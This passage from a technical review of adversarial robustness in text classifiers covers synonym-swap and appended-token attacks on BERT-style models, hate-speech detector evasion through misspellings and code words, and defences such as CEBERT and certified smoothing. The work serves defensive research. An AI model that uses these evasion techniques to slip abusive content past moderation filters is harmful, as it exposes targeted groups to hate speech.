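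Raman and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the randomly initialised head. When they kept the standard method but removed one of the head's two layers, which had 768 × 768 random weights, accuracy on BoolQ rose to 37.4%, slightly better than with a single template. Accuracy was 37.5% when they first trained the final layer on its own, so that it was no longer random when full training began, and fell to 33.9% when they put a random layer back in front of it. They argue that fitting random weights distorts what the model learned in pretraining.

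Another experiment supports the role of pretraining. Without pretraining, RoBERTa scored 11.7% on BoolQ under attack with prompts and 14.8% with the standard method, so prompts no longer had an advantage. The meaning of the answer words hardly mattered, since a pretrained model still reached 42.1% with "jack" and "john" as the two answers.

The standard and prompted models learned from the same labelled texts, with the same correlations between words and labels, so the gap between them must come from how they were trained. Cues could still be a cause, because a model that keeps more of its pretraining might also rely on them less.

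### Prompted models still rely on word overlap

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) had already measured this for one cue, word overlap, in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They fine-tuned a larger RoBERTa with prompts on 512 MNLI pairs per label and tested it on HANS, the test set for that cue. It scored 54.8%, against 52.6% for a model with a classification head. Before fine-tuning, the prompted model had scored 62.6% on HANS but only 51.1% on MNLI. Fine-tuning taught the model to rely on the cue as it learned the task, and the prompts did little to prevent this.

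Together, the two studies suggest that prompts make a model harder to flip but barely reduce its reliance on at least one important spurious cue. However, the studies used different tasks, model sizes and amounts of data, and Utama and colleagues ran no attacks. A direct test would measure how easily a model flips and how much it relies on the cue in the same model.

Penalising changes to the pretrained weights, to preserve pretrained knowledge, clearly helped against cues but made almost no difference to adversarial robustness. Utama and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones, which raised the HANS score to 60.2% but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried a similar penalty during adversarial training on IMDB. BERT's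 accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.1% under PWWS, the dictionary-based attack, but fell from 74.8% to 73.9% under another synonym attack.

Their own method, RIFT, did somewhat better, reaching 70.1% and 77.2%. It rewards the model for keeping its internal features informative about those of the original pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 40.7% and 38.1%, so adversarial training still accounts for most of the improvement.

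### Penalising sensitivity

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. They added a penalty on how much the output can change near each training text:

penalty = (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x̃ᵢ), f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ stands for the word vectors of text i, and D measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. A second part of the method keeps each training update from changing the predictions too abruptly, which also helps preserve pretrained knowledge.

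SMART raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 85.6%, and on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, from 63.5% to 71.2%. It also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI, the pairs that people wrote to fool language models, from 53.7% to 57.1% when the training data included ANLI examples.

The penalty applies equally to legitimate words and spurious cues. It limited perturbations to ε = 0.00001, far less than the distance between two different words, so a network could satisfy the penalty and still react strongly to "nobody". Jiang and colleagues did not measure reliance on cues. The closest evidence is from Pereira and colleagues, who improved BERT's score on HANS by training with equally small perturbations. The penalty could therefore plausibly reduce reliance on cues as a side effect, but this has not been shown to explain any gain under word-level attacks.

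### Limiting what the model can store

A different approach limits how much information a model keeps about its input. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, train a model to maximise

I(Y; T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Tₖⱼ; Z)

Y is the label, Xᵢ is the i-th of n words, Tᵢ is the model's internal vector for that word, T is all these vectors together, and Z is the model's summary of the sentence. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises detail about individual words. The third ties the summary to words k₁, k₂ and so on, which are selected because the loss is moderately sensitive to them. The method excludes the most sensitive words as fragile and the least sensitive, such as punctuation, as uninformative.

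This could reduce reliance on cues, since a model that relies on "nobody" will be very sensitive to it. But the model would be just as sensitive to a legitimate word that decides the answer, and the first term rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe the method as filtering out spurious features, but they did not measure reliance on any particular cue.

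InfoBERT's main test against TextFooler also overstates the gain. It used texts made by attacking ordinary models, so the attack never searched for InfoBERT's own weaknesses. On SNLI examples made to fool BERT, InfoBERT raised accuracy from 0.0% to 36.7%. On examples made to fool RoBERTa, ordinary BERT scored 44.9% and InfoBERT 45.4%. Raman and colleagues attacked InfoBERT directly and found a real but smaller benefit. On BoolQ, InfoBERT kept 38.0% accuracy under TextFooler, about the same as simple adversarial training.

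Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) measured cues under a related penalty in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. They added noise to BERT's summary of the sentence pair and penalised the information that got through. They reasoned that a model needs many superficial cues to match a few meaningful features, so a tight limit on information should favour the meaningful features.

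After training on 6,000 SNLI pairs, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze the model and trained a new classifier to guess the label from its representation of the hypothesis alone. The classifier reached 53.7% accuracy with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with the penalty, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The penalty also raised the full model's accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong by 2.6 points, twice the gain on SNLI as a whole. Together, these results make it likely that the penalty reduced the influence of cues, though low hypothesis-only accuracy does not prove that the full model stopped using them. They did not test the model under attack, so their results do not show whether the penalty improves adversarial robustness.

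### Training on the worst mixture of synonyms

Adversarial training works better when the artificial changes to the word vectors resemble real edits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences under equal limits on the attacker, including a cap on the share of words it could replace. TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%. Adding ready-made adversarial texts to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 38.6%. The best method, an existing form of adversarial training that Li and colleagues modified to allow larger changes to the vectors, beat the previous best result by 13.6 points.

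A larger limit also admits changes that correspond to no synonym. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, therefore restricted the changes to mixtures of a word's permitted substitutes. In their method, ASCC, word i gets the vector

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

where v(sᵢⱼ) is the vector of its j-th substitute and the word itself counts as one of them. For each training text, the program searches for the weights w that most change the prediction, and then trains the model to predict the same label as before. An extra term in the search favours weights concentrated on one substitute, since a real attacker has to choose a single word. (The same search can also serve as an attack.)

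On IMDB, ASCC raised an LSTM's accuracy under the synonym attack PWWS from 0.2% to 77.1%. Much of the protection comes from the word vectors. An LSTM trained normally but starting from ASCC's vectors kept 73.4% accuracy under a different synonym attack, compared with 7.9% without them.

Of these defences, ASCC is the most likely to suppress chance cues as a side effect. Training the model to treat "certainly" and "definitely" alike removes any advantage an attacker could gain from swapping them. Its success therefore fits Kuleshov and colleagues' theory of rare words, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the network had never learned that the words were synonyms. Checking whether the gain is largest for synonyms whose label counts differ most could separate the two explanations, but Dong and colleagues do not report this test.

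ASCC would do little about "nobody" or sentence length, because swapping synonyms doesn't remove those cues. It is also limited in practice because, as Li and colleagues point out, it assumes that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested classifiers built from two model families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. Their main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to append to a text. On IMDB, it fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam classification, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

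Adversarial training had a more consistent effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. In spam detection, however, training against adversarial tokens at the end of a text did not reliably protect models of any size against such tokens at the beginning. This suggests that the training had not removed a general weakness.

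Results from 2026 also show no steady benefit from size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares versions of an answer-grading model with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often against larger versions, but the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust.

Synonym swaps and other small word edits are a different kind of attack from added tokens and sentences. For small word edits, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that, among older models, an LSTM was the easiest to fool, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa, as expected. Most successful attacks on each model still changed only one word.

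In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (January 2025) used synonym attacks on ten models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models learned to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias from 600 training examples. In half of the experiments, they first trained on a larger dataset for one of the other kinds of bias. This often increased both accuracy and fragility. For GPT-2 on gender bias, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1% and the attacks' success rate from 39.7% to 47.8%.

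Larger models suffer less from this effect on average, as Turbal and colleagues conclude, but they were not more robust to begin with. Without the extra training, attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Gemma 2B and 50% against Phi-2, averaged over the three datasets, compared with 44% against the much smaller GPT-2. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of the training method, because the three largest models used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones that start out partly random. If random weights cause fragility, as Raman and colleagues argue, LoRA may have hidden a benefit of size.

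Turbal and colleagues mention reliance on superficial cues as a possible reason for the added fragility but did not measure that reliance. Other studies disagree on whether larger models rely less on such cues. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) finds that larger models have a smaller gap in accuracy between sentence pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and pairs where it misleads. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tests several kinds of cue in text classification and finds that larger models are not necessarily more robust to them.

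## A penalty on the causal strength of hate words

People who want to post abuse try to evade hate speech detectors by misspelling slurs or replacing them with code words. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection via Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, Tiwari, Yuan and Zhang (2022) attribute the detectors' weakness to a spurious correlation and use a causal graph to derive a loss intended to remove it. When the abusive words are altered, their model, CEBERT, classifies far more texts correctly than ordinary BERT. But part of this gain arises because CEBERT is more likely to label any text hateful. CEBERT also learns to discount words that are often what makes a text hateful.

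### Intent, target words and the rest of the text

Tiwari and colleagues split each text into *target words* H, usually hateful or emotional words that a user might alter, and the remaining text X. In their example, a user writes that the country has had enough of a religious group and calls its members maggots. "Maggots" is H and everything else is X. The graph also contains the user's intent I, which is hidden because no dataset records it. A hateful user chooses both the insult and the message around it, and both influence the label Y:

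I → H, I → X, H → Y, X → Y

The remaining text X is linked to the label Y directly (X → Y) and indirectly through the user's intent I and the hate words H (X ← I → H → Y). Because of the indirect path, a harmless phrase that often appears next to a slur will predict the hateful label. Tiwari and colleagues call this path the spurious correlation. An attacker who changes the slur breaks the correlation, and a detector that depends on it fails.

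### Cutting an arrow

To measure how much the detour matters, they use a definition from *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012). Suppose an arrow is cut like a wire, and its loose end receives random values that are as frequent as those of the variable where the arrow starts, but independent of everything else. The *causal strength* of the arrow is how much this changes the joint distribution of all the variables.

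Janzing and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random, whatever their age or wishes. In the hate speech graph, cutting H → Y means dealing out the target words to texts at random, whatever the rest of the text says. The label then has the distribution

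P_cut(y | x) = Σ_h′ P(y | x, h′) P(h′)

The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and this one. That is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical:

C = Σ_{x,h,y} P(x, h, y) log [ P(y | x, h) / P_cut(y | x) ]

Cutting an arrow averages over target words using P(h′), while ignoring the target word averages using P(h′ | x), which favours the words that usually accompany x. If a phrase almost always appears with the same slur, ignoring the slur loses almost no information, however much the slur influences the label. Cutting the arrow reveals this influence because it pairs the phrase with words drawn independently of it.

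The definition assumes that no hidden variable influences more than one observed variable, but intent influences both H and X. This is harmless here because the strength of H → Y depends only on how the label responds to its direct causes and how often those causes occur together. It would matter if intent also caused the label directly, as the writer's true motive does in the graph in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025). Annotators see only the text and sometimes its context, so leaving out that arrow is defensible for human labels.

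### From causal strength to a training loss

The loss follows in four steps:

1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so C splits into two sums:

   C = Σ P(x, h, y) log P(y | x, h) − Σ P(x, h, y) log Σ_h′ P(y | x, h′) P(h′)

2. Nobody knows the true probabilities. Put the classifier's output f(y | x, h) in place of P(y | x, h), and the average over the N training texts in place of the sum weighted by P(x, h, y). The first sum becomes −L_CE, where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy:

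   L_CE = −(1/N) Σⱼ log f(yⱼ | xⱼ, hⱼ)

3. The second sum, with its minus sign, becomes

   L_I = −(1/N) Σⱼ log Σ_h′ f(yⱼ | xⱼ, h′) P(h′)

4. So C is approximately L_I − L_CE. Adding λ times this to the ordinary loss gives

   L = L_CE + λ(L_I − L_CE) = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_I

To compute L_I, one puts each possible target word into the text in turn, averages the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, and takes the logarithm of the average. (The published formula omits h′ from the classifier's input. Read literally, it would make L_I the same as ordinary cross-entropy, apart from a constant.)

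The second part of the loss is also a back-door adjustment. Setting X from outside deletes the arrow I → X, so the target word no longer has anything to do with the rest of the text:

p(y | do(x)) = Σᵢ Σ_h′ P(i) P(h′ | i) P(y | x, h′) = Σ_h′ P(h′) P(y | x, h′)

Summing over all intents leaves only the overall frequency of each word, so the formula can be used without knowing the intent. The result is identical to P_cut(y | x). With λ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 it fits only the adjusted distribution. Tiwari and colleagues therefore describe their loss as a generalisation of back-door adjustment, in which λ sets how far the method moves from ordinary training towards full adjustment.

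### A failure on a rare word

Suppose there are three target words, and the classifier's confidence in the right label for a text depends on which of them the text contains.

| Target word | Frequency | Probability of the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The new term averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm:

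L_I = −log(0.5 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10) = −log 0.865 ≈ 0.145

Training on copies of the text with randomly drawn target words would take the logarithms first and then average:

0.5 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.277

Most of the second figure comes from word C, which the classifier gets badly wrong, but the new term penalises this failure only weakly. A small increase in the probability for word C would reduce the average loss almost nine times as much as it would reduce L_I. If that probability fell to zero, L_I would rise only to 0.157, while the average loss would grow without limit. An attacker who can choose the word will choose C and succeed. The ordinary part of the loss corrects the failure only on training texts that actually contain C.

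With the same numbers, the estimate of causal strength can be negative, which is impossible for a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the three words occurred in this text with the frequencies in the table, L_CE would be 0.277 and the estimated strength would be 0.145 − 0.277 = −0.132. The error comes from step 2, which takes the labels from the data and the probabilities from the classifier, although the formula is a divergence only if the two agree. The divergence is 0.205 when calculated from the classifier's own outputs.

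A penalty on that figure would make the three outputs more similar. The published loss instead rewards the classifier for giving the right label a high probability on average across the words. This can reduce the classifier's dependence on any particular word, but the method is closer to training on edited copies than its derivation suggests.

### The data and the two attacks

Tiwari and colleagues built a list of 572 target words, 446 of them hateful and 126 positive. To keep the sum in L_I short, they used only 16 words drawn at random from this list, with frequencies taken from the training data. They set λ to 0.5.

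They combined three datasets and kept only texts with at least one word from the list. This left 27,368 texts, of which 22,550 (82.4%) counted as hateful. They used a fifth of the texts for testing and repeated each experiment five times. One attack replaced every listed word in a test text with a random word from the list, and the other misspelled every listed word.

The table compares CEBERT with BERT, four other models and a trivial detector that calls every text hateful. HateBERT is BERT further pretrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. MixADA adds adversarial examples to the training data, TAVAT is a form of adversarial training, and RanMask is a certified defence. For each class, *macro F1* combines the share of the class's texts that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. It then averages the scores for the two classes, so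 the regular class counts as much as the hateful one, although it has far fewer texts.

| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, replaced (%) | Accuracy, misspelled (%) | Macro F1, clean | Macro F1, replaced | Macro F1, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BERT | 90.9 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 0.840 | 0.596 | 0.654 |
| HateBERT | 91.0 | 70.3 | 73.7 | 0.846 | 0.606 | 0.666 |
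| MixADA | 91.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 0.854 | 0.604 | 0.656 |
| TAVAT | 91.6 | 67.6 | 72.7 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.660 |
| RanMask | 90.8 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 0.840 | 0.592 | 0.642 |
| CEBERT | 87.6 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 0.774 | 0.750 | 0.752 |

Replacing the listed words lowered BERT's accuracy by 21.3 points and CEBERT's by only 1.7, so CEBERT clearly depends much less on which listed word a text contains. It was also robust to replacements rarely or never used as substitutes in training, since the attack drew on all 572 words and the loss on 16, and the misspellings were not on the list.

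The other defences barely helped, and on misspelled texts three of the four models compared with BERT were slightly less accurate than it. This is not surprising, because such defences usually prepare a model for synonyms or small changes to its word vectors, but the replacement words in these attacks can have any meaning. Only CEBERT had access to the list of words that the attacks would change.

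The experiments therefore lack a comparison with BERT trained on copies of the texts with random words from the same list. That training would have given BERT the same information without a causal graph, and its loss on the three-word example would have been the stricter 0.277. Without that comparison, the results show that training a model to handle changes to the listed words works, but not that the causal derivation adds anything.

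### How much comes from answering "hateful"

The trivial detector has an accuracy of 82.4% on all three test sets, because the attacks leave the labels as they were. CEBERT beats it by about 3.5 points on the edited texts, while BERT does worse than it. Macro F1 is a fairer measure, and there CEBERT's scores of about 0.75 are well above 0.45. It has learned to tell the classes apart, but the two classes fare very differently. The share of regular texts that each model gets right follows from the published accuracy, the share of hateful texts it finds and the make-up of the data:

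| Test texts | BERT, hateful texts right | BERT, regular texts right | CEBERT, hateful texts right | CEBERT, regular texts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | about 75% | 94% | about 60% |
| Replaced | 72% | about 57% | 92% | about 56% |
| Misspelled | 73% | about 75% | 92% | about 57% |

On clean texts, CEBERT detects almost as many hateful texts as BERT does, but it wrongly flags about 40% of the regular ones, compared with 25% for BERT. This is probably because positive words on the list helped BERT to recognise regular texts. A model that has learned to disregard the listed words has less evidence to use, and without that evidence "hateful" is the guess most likely to be right in these data.

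On misspelled texts, CEBERT finds 19 percentage points more of the hateful texts than BERT, but it also wrongly flags about 18 points more of the regular ones. The average of the two columns is about 74% for BERT and 75% for CEBERT, so almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from hateful texts being so common in this dataset. On a real platform, where most posts are harmless, CEBERT could make more mistakes than BERT. It would be useful to compare CEBERT with a version of BERT that flags texts at a lower probability, which might produce much of the same gain. The benefit is more convincing on texts with replaced words, where CEBERT finds 20 points more of the hateful texts and is almost as accurate as BERT on the regular ones.

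Tiwari and colleagues also varied λ. Training on L_I alone gave the best results on edited texts but slightly worse results on clean texts, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 balanced the two. They report only the F1 score for the hateful class, on which the trivial detector would score 0.90 and CEBERT scores between 0.92 and 0.93. The comparison therefore does not show how many regular texts the detector mislabels at each value of λ.

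### Whether a slur is a spurious cue

The arrow that the method weakens, H → Y, is a causal arrow in Tiwari and colleagues' own graph. Janzing and colleagues designed their measure for real influence and not for spurious correlation, so a large value means that the word matters to the label. The graph also gives little reason to distrust an ordinary classifier. X and H are the only direct causes of Y, and intent reaches the label only through them. If someone set the whole text from outside, the label would have the same distribution as if the text had merely been observed:

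p(y | do(x, h)) = p(y | x, h)

A classifier that reads the whole text is trained to estimate p(y | x, h). The path through intent misleads only a model that is given X without H. The film-review graph is different, because the type of reviewer has its own arrow to the label. A real network may still rely too heavily on slurs because limited data kept it from learning p(y | x, h) correctly, but the graph does not mark that error as a spurious correlation.

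Researchers disagree about when a word's correlation with a label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes two views. One is that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on combinations of words. The other is that a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. A slur's correlation with the hate label is spurious only on the first view.

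*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features more finely, using two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature with a random word that fits the context changes the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label produces the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary without being sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the words around it. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency.

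They also tested the effect of removing each kind of feature. They trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs in which the feature and the label were independent, then erased the feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing a planted "!!" did no significant harm, but erasing word overlap, which is often necessary for judging entailment, greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group of pairs. Because the feature and the label were uncorrelated in the training data, a correlation there cannot explain the lost accuracy.

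A slur's place in this scheme depends on how the label is defined, which differs across the three datasets. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, count any tweet with profanity as offensive, so adding a swear word is by definition sufficient for that label. de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, require a deliberate attack on a group because of its identity, and warn in their guidelines that pejorative language alone is not enough. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, gave their annotators the same warning. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Annotators labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech and another 76% only offensive, so the lexicon's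 words are good evidence of offence but poor evidence of hate.

The "hateful" label in the combined dataset must mostly mark offensive language. Davidson and colleagues' data contain about 1,240 hate speech tweets, Zampieri and colleagues' data contain 4,640 offensive ones, and the forum data contain 1,119 hateful sentences. These add up to about 7,000 texts, far short of the 22,550 labelled "hateful". At least two thirds of the "hateful" texts must therefore be tweets that Davidson and colleagues' annotators had judged offensive but not hate speech. Many of these were labelled because of a swear word, so a penalty on that word's influence removes real evidence.

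Other work on hate speech classifies words by their role. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) excludes hate-lexicon words from its search for spurious cues because they are genuine signs of toxicity. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) distinguishes harmless mentions of identity, such as "Muslim", from slurs and from general swear words. It groups slurs with terms that the targeted group has reclaimed, which may offend or not depending on who says them. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli also separate spurious from authentic cues, and find that different spurious cues need different treatments.

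Some cues are plainly spurious. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) cites a study in which "football" and "commentator" were among the words most closely tied to the hateful label because of how the researchers collected the texts. Penalising such words would fit the causal argument much better than penalising slurs. Another option is to match a word's effect on the model to an estimate of its true effect, instead of reducing the word's effect on the model.

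### Code words and an attacker who can choose

The best defence of the method is that people who want to avoid detection replace slurs, often with words of unrelated meaning. Tiwari and colleagues cite users who wrote "Google" for African Americans and "Skittles" for Muslims. Even if slurs are a legitimate sign of hate rather than a spurious one, they are unreliable because users can change them at will. A detector that can recognise hatred from the rest of the message is then more useful, and some loss of accuracy on unaltered texts may be worth it.

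This argument justifies only part of CEBERT's loss, though. People who evade filters remove slurs from hateful posts, but they have little reason to add slurs to harmless ones. A detector could therefore treat the presence of a slur as evidence of hate without treating its absence as evidence that a post is harmless. But the loss also trains the model to keep classifying a regular text as regular after a slur has replaced one of its words.

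The experiment does not include code words either. The replacements came from the target list, and 78% of that list consists of hateful words, so the attack usually replaced one abusive word with another or put an abusive word into a regular text. In the second case, a tweet that was regular under Zampieri and colleagues' rules would become offensive, and a changed prediction from BERT would be correct. The attack could also replace an offensive tweet's only swear word with a compliment. Tiwari and colleagues kept the original labels and did not ask people to check the edited texts.

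Both attacks made random edits rather than searching for damaging ones, so strictly speaking they were not adversarial. An adaptive attacker would try every listed word and keep the one that does the most harm, exploiting the weakness shown by the three-word example. Such an attacker could also edit the rest of the text, which CEBERT now relies on more heavily. The results under random edits are weak evidence of how CEBERT would perform against either strategy.

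Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a list of the words that users might change, and may do worse if the list is incomplete. This is a serious restriction because people use code words to avoid such lists. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, similarly object that the fixed lists used in earlier penalties cover too few words and need regular updates by experts. Their method finds the words to penalise during training and updates the list as it goes. It improved results on hate speech from other datasets, which tests distribution shift rather than attacks. Zhang, Chen and Yang, in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, object that word lists also miss larger patterns, and search for patterns of grammar instead.

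### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of CEBERT. Zhao and colleagues cite it but do not include it in their comparisons. Their own model, CADET, splits its representation of a post into the writer's motive, the target, the style and the setting, and predicts the label from the motive alone. They tested it on edits that are closer to real evasion than random swaps. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 openly hateful tweets as insinuation or coded language, and human checkers kept 375 that preserved the meaning and the target. After training only on open hate speech, CADET had a macro F1 of 0.76 on these texts, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier causal method and 0.56 for HateBERT.

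All 375 texts are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would classify them all correctly. Zhao and colleagues also made harmless rewrites but left them out of the scores. It's also unclear how much the causal design contributes. In one of their experiments, removing the term that keeps predictions the same when the style changes lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, but removing that term together with six others lowered it only to 0.89.

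*HateCheck* (2020), a collection of short test cases, would be a better test of CEBERT. It tests separately for reclaimed slurs, harmless profanity, spellings meant to avoid detection, and hate expressed with slurs. CEBERT should do better than BERT on reclaimed slurs and harmless profanity if it no longer gives abusive words too much weight, but worse on both if it has mainly become more likely to label text hateful.

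## Smoothing over a confounder to certify predictions

Tiwari and colleagues tested CEBERT only against random edits. A certificate also covers an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit within a stated set. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the graph of film reviewers in 2022, derived a certified defence from that graph called Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS). CISS certified more reviews than the two earlier methods they compared it with, but its certificates would be just as valid if the causal graph were wrong.

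### From back-door adjustment to an average over noise

In the graph, a style variable N influences both the text X and the label Y. Back-door adjustment removes this influence by averaging over all styles at their overall frequencies. If style varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

Zhao and colleagues then make two substitutions. They treat style as random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and they replace p(y | x, n) with the output of a classifier f that receives the input with the noise added:

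p(y | do(x)) ≈ E_n[f_y(x + n)], where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The right-hand side is *randomised smoothing*, a known defence for image classifiers that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a smoothed classifier captures the causal effect of the text on the label, and Kaddour and colleagues repeat this in their survey without questioning it.

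CISS adds Gaussian noise to a vector that an encoder computes from the text, because noise can't be added directly to words. A guarantee then requires a limit on how far an attacker's word swaps can move that vector. An older method supplies this limit.

### Interval bounds for word swaps

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) calculates the lowest and highest value that each number inside a network could take under any permitted edit. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used it to train the first models with a guarantee against a very large family of word swaps. Their attacker may replace every word with any of up to eight neighbours, taken from word vectors that keep antonyms apart. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ versions. The method works as follows:

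1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the vectors of its permitted substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the substitutes.
2. Go through the network layer by layer, and calculate the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs.
3. If the right label wins even at the worst end of the final range, no permitted combination of swaps can change the answer.

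The boxes also contain points that match no word. Suppose a word has one substitute, and their vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A unit that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for both words, but the box also includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the calculated range is −1 to 1. This overestimate can grow with every layer. Jia and colleagues reduced it by adding the worst-case loss to the training objective and by letting the network transform the word vectors before calculating the boxes.

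Their best model, a convolutional network, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Its accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines edited texts, was 75.0%, so the guarantee was nearly as strong as it could be. Under the same attack, the network's accuracy was 7.9% after ordinary training and 35.2% after training on randomly edited copies. Certified training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

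Synonyms form chains, so giving them all the same vector, which might seem simpler, would also merge words with different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that following these chains would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which included both "good" and "bad".

### The certificate

IBP does not work for BERT, because the ranges become too wide after so many layers. CISS therefore uses interval bounds only for the encoder, a shallow convolutional network, and relies on noise for everything after it. Let s(x) be the encoder's vector for text x, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest values that its i-th coordinate can take under the permitted swaps. No combination of swaps can move the vector further than

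R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² )

The program then adds noise to s(x) many times, and BERT classifies each noisy vector (a small network first converts it into a form that BERT can process). Let p_A be a lower bound on the share of votes for the winning label. The certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The certification theorem states that if p_A is greater than one half and R̂ ≤ R, the majority answer is the same for every permitted version of the text.

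The radius R comes from the worst case, a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary. If the vector moves a distance d straight towards that boundary, the winner's share of votes falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = R. The share falls no faster for any other classifier with the same p_A.

With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A shift of 1.0 would leave the winner with at least 61% of the votes. Suppose the encoder's vector has two coordinates, and the permitted swaps can change them by at most 0.4 and 0.6. Then R̂ = √(0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.72, which is less than 1.28, so the prediction is certified. If R̂ were 1.5, the prediction would not be certified, although it might still be robust.

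### Training and sampling

The training loss has two parts:

L = E[−log f_y(s(x) + n)] + γ E[max(0, R̂ − R + m)]

The first is ordinary cross-entropy on noisy vectors. The second penalises the model unless the radius exceeds the possible movement by a margin m. In the example above, the gap is 1.28 − 0.72 = 0.56, so with m = 1 the penalty is 0.44 before multiplication by γ. The model can reduce it by making the votes more decisive or by moving the vectors of permitted substitutes closer together. (During training, R uses the classifier's average probabilities instead of votes, because counts of votes have no useful gradient.)

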